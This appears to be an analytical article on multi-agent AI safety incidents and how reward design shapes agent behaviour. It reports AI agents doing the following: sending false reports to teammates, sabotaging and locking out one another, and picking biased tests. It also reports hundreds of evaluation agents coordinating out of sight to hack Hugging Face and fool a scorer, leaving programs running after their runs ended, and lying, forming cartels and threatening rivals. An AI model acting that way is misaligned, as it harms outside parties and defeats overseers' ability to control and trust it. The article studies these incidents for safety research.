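Huang and colleagues also found agents leaving unpopular work to others. Three agents had five rounds to divide up the three steps of a project, which failed if any step went unclaimed. Failures became more common when some steps paid much less for the time they took. In one version, two steps each paid 0.25 points per unit of time and the third paid 1.25. All three runs of this version failed because the agents put off claiming the low-paying steps in the hope that someone else would, even though they knew this would make the project fail. This is direct evidence that changing individual payoffs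 changes behavior, but it comes from very few runs, and the agents read about the payoffs instead of being trained on them.

Instructing agents to put the team first didn't guarantee honesty. Two simulated drones explored a grid, each told to maximize the team's score first and its own score second. One drone knew the value of every square and had to pass the values on to the other. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false. In one round, it reported a square worth 1 as worth 2, and a square worth 2 as worth 0. Its partner took the first square, and the informed drone took the second. The team scored 3, the maximum possible, so the lie only changed which drone got the better square.

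Even a small weight on individual results can therefore give an agent a reason to mislead a teammate when the team's score doesn't depend on which agent gets what. But Huang and colleagues didn't test drones that had only the team goal, so some of the false reports may have been ordinary mistakes.

### Incompatible instructions

Anthropic placed three copies of a model on separate virtual computers and told each to convert the same Python program, on a fourth computer, into a different target language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

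With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although they shared the same weights, they shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, sometimes after one of them had already locked out the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. All the models had the same kind of instructions, so the assigned goals can't explain this difference.

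The agents' principals would not always want a truce. In many cases, the agents cleaned up their sabotage and asked a human to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a performance contest among the three languages, and the losing agents gave up their original instructions. One agent had looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favor its own language.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

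In July 2026, OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its internal systems and some private data. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

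Some agents coordinated the work, while others worked on particular parts of the attack. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions, and later a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

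METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
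| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of their analysis. They warn that the model's analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

Many agents had already worked out their flags without using the intended flaw. They believed the scorer would check their method, so they looked for a way to fool the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its scorer made no such check. The attack therefore did not improve their scores.

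### Can separate tasks produce a common interest?

These agents had separate tasks, but a method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent could use it without leaving less for the others. They therefore had a common interest in finding such a method, even without a team reward.

Agents with a common interest can still be tempted to free-ride. Suppose a risky test lowers the chance that the agent running it passes its own task by 10 percentage points, but the information it produces raises the chance for each of 700 agents by 0.1 points. The group can expect to gain 0.7 passes from the information and lose 0.1 from the risk. But the agent that runs the test loses 10 points and gains only 0.1, so if it cares only about its own score, it should leave the test to another agent.

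METR noticed no such free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and some ran tests that could ruin their own chances of success. For example, a few left behind programs that would send information about the scorer to the board after their runs ended.

Self-interest may explain some of these sacrifices. The coordinators often recruited agents that were nearly out of time. Other agents believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early. An agent that expects to fail anyway has almost nothing to lose from a risky test. One agent that still expected to pass removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

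But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective", and some gave in to pressure from others. METR also didn't measure how much each of the 1,200 agents contributed, so it may have missed some free-riders. The evidence suggests that a common interest in scoring can lead agents with separate tasks to cooperate, but their willingness to make sacrifices probably also came from habits they had learned in training.

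### What is known about their rewards?

OpenAI says that training sometimes rewarded the research model for breaking the rules. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI also says that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

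OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised their own ways to communicate, and training then reinforced the behavior. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents carried the habit over from training in which collaboration was useful.

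OpenAI hasn't said whether agents that worked together in training shared a reward, earned separate rewards or received a mix of both. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the published report.

Either kind of reward could have contributed. An individual reward can teach an agent to look for other agents' answers, since using one raises its own score, but it gives the agent less reason to leave answers for others. Under GRPO with individual scores, helping other attempts at the same task would even lower the helper's score relative to the group's average. A team reward would more directly encourage agents to leave useful messages. However, the messages don't prove that there was a team reward, because OpenAI found that agents often wrote the first notes for their own use or to test a system, and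 others then discovered them.

### Testing the proposed explanations

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a broader account published for the Cooperative AI Foundation on the same day as the METR and OpenAI reports, Anderson argues that a group of agents can be less safe than its members. The incident supports this most clearly with regard to what agents can do. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not learn how the scorer treated that answer. Only agents that were still running could receive and use this information.

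It is less clear that the group made its members behave worse. Some agents justified the attack by noting that their peers were taking part. But agents tended to find the message board while already looking for ways to cheat, as Anderson acknowledges, so they may have been more willing to misbehave from the start. Running the same agents with and without the board would show how much the group affected their behavior.

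Anderson also warns that copies of a model may fail together. The repeated branch names and the speed with which agents joined the attack support this. Of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, over 90 percent took part. But the agents could also read and persuade one another, so we can't tell from this incident how much was due to shared weights and how much to communication. A few agents refused to join, so copies of a model don't always make the same choice.

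A more speculative claim is that groups acting without permission will tend toward more ambitious goals than single agents, because an ambitious agent has more reason to recruit others. Anderson calls the evidence from the incident mixed. Agents did seek help when they were stuck, though a difficult task isn't necessarily an ambitious goal. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The group sought ever wider access to computers, but mostly for the same modest purpose of passing the evaluation.

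Anderson expects that fully cooperative training may encourage collusion, competitive training may encourage exploitation, and rewarding agents for their contributions may encourage free-riding and false claims of credit. The last prediction depends on how the designer measures contributions. If agents earn credit for appearing useful, they have a reason to exaggerate. An accurate difference reward removes that reason, and it falls when an agent stops doing useful work.

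The prediction about competitive training has some direct support. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents run competing vending-machine businesses, some Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. This is better evidence of a cause than the Hugging Face incident, because the training itself changed. But it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible, and neither is simply a choice between team and individual rewards.
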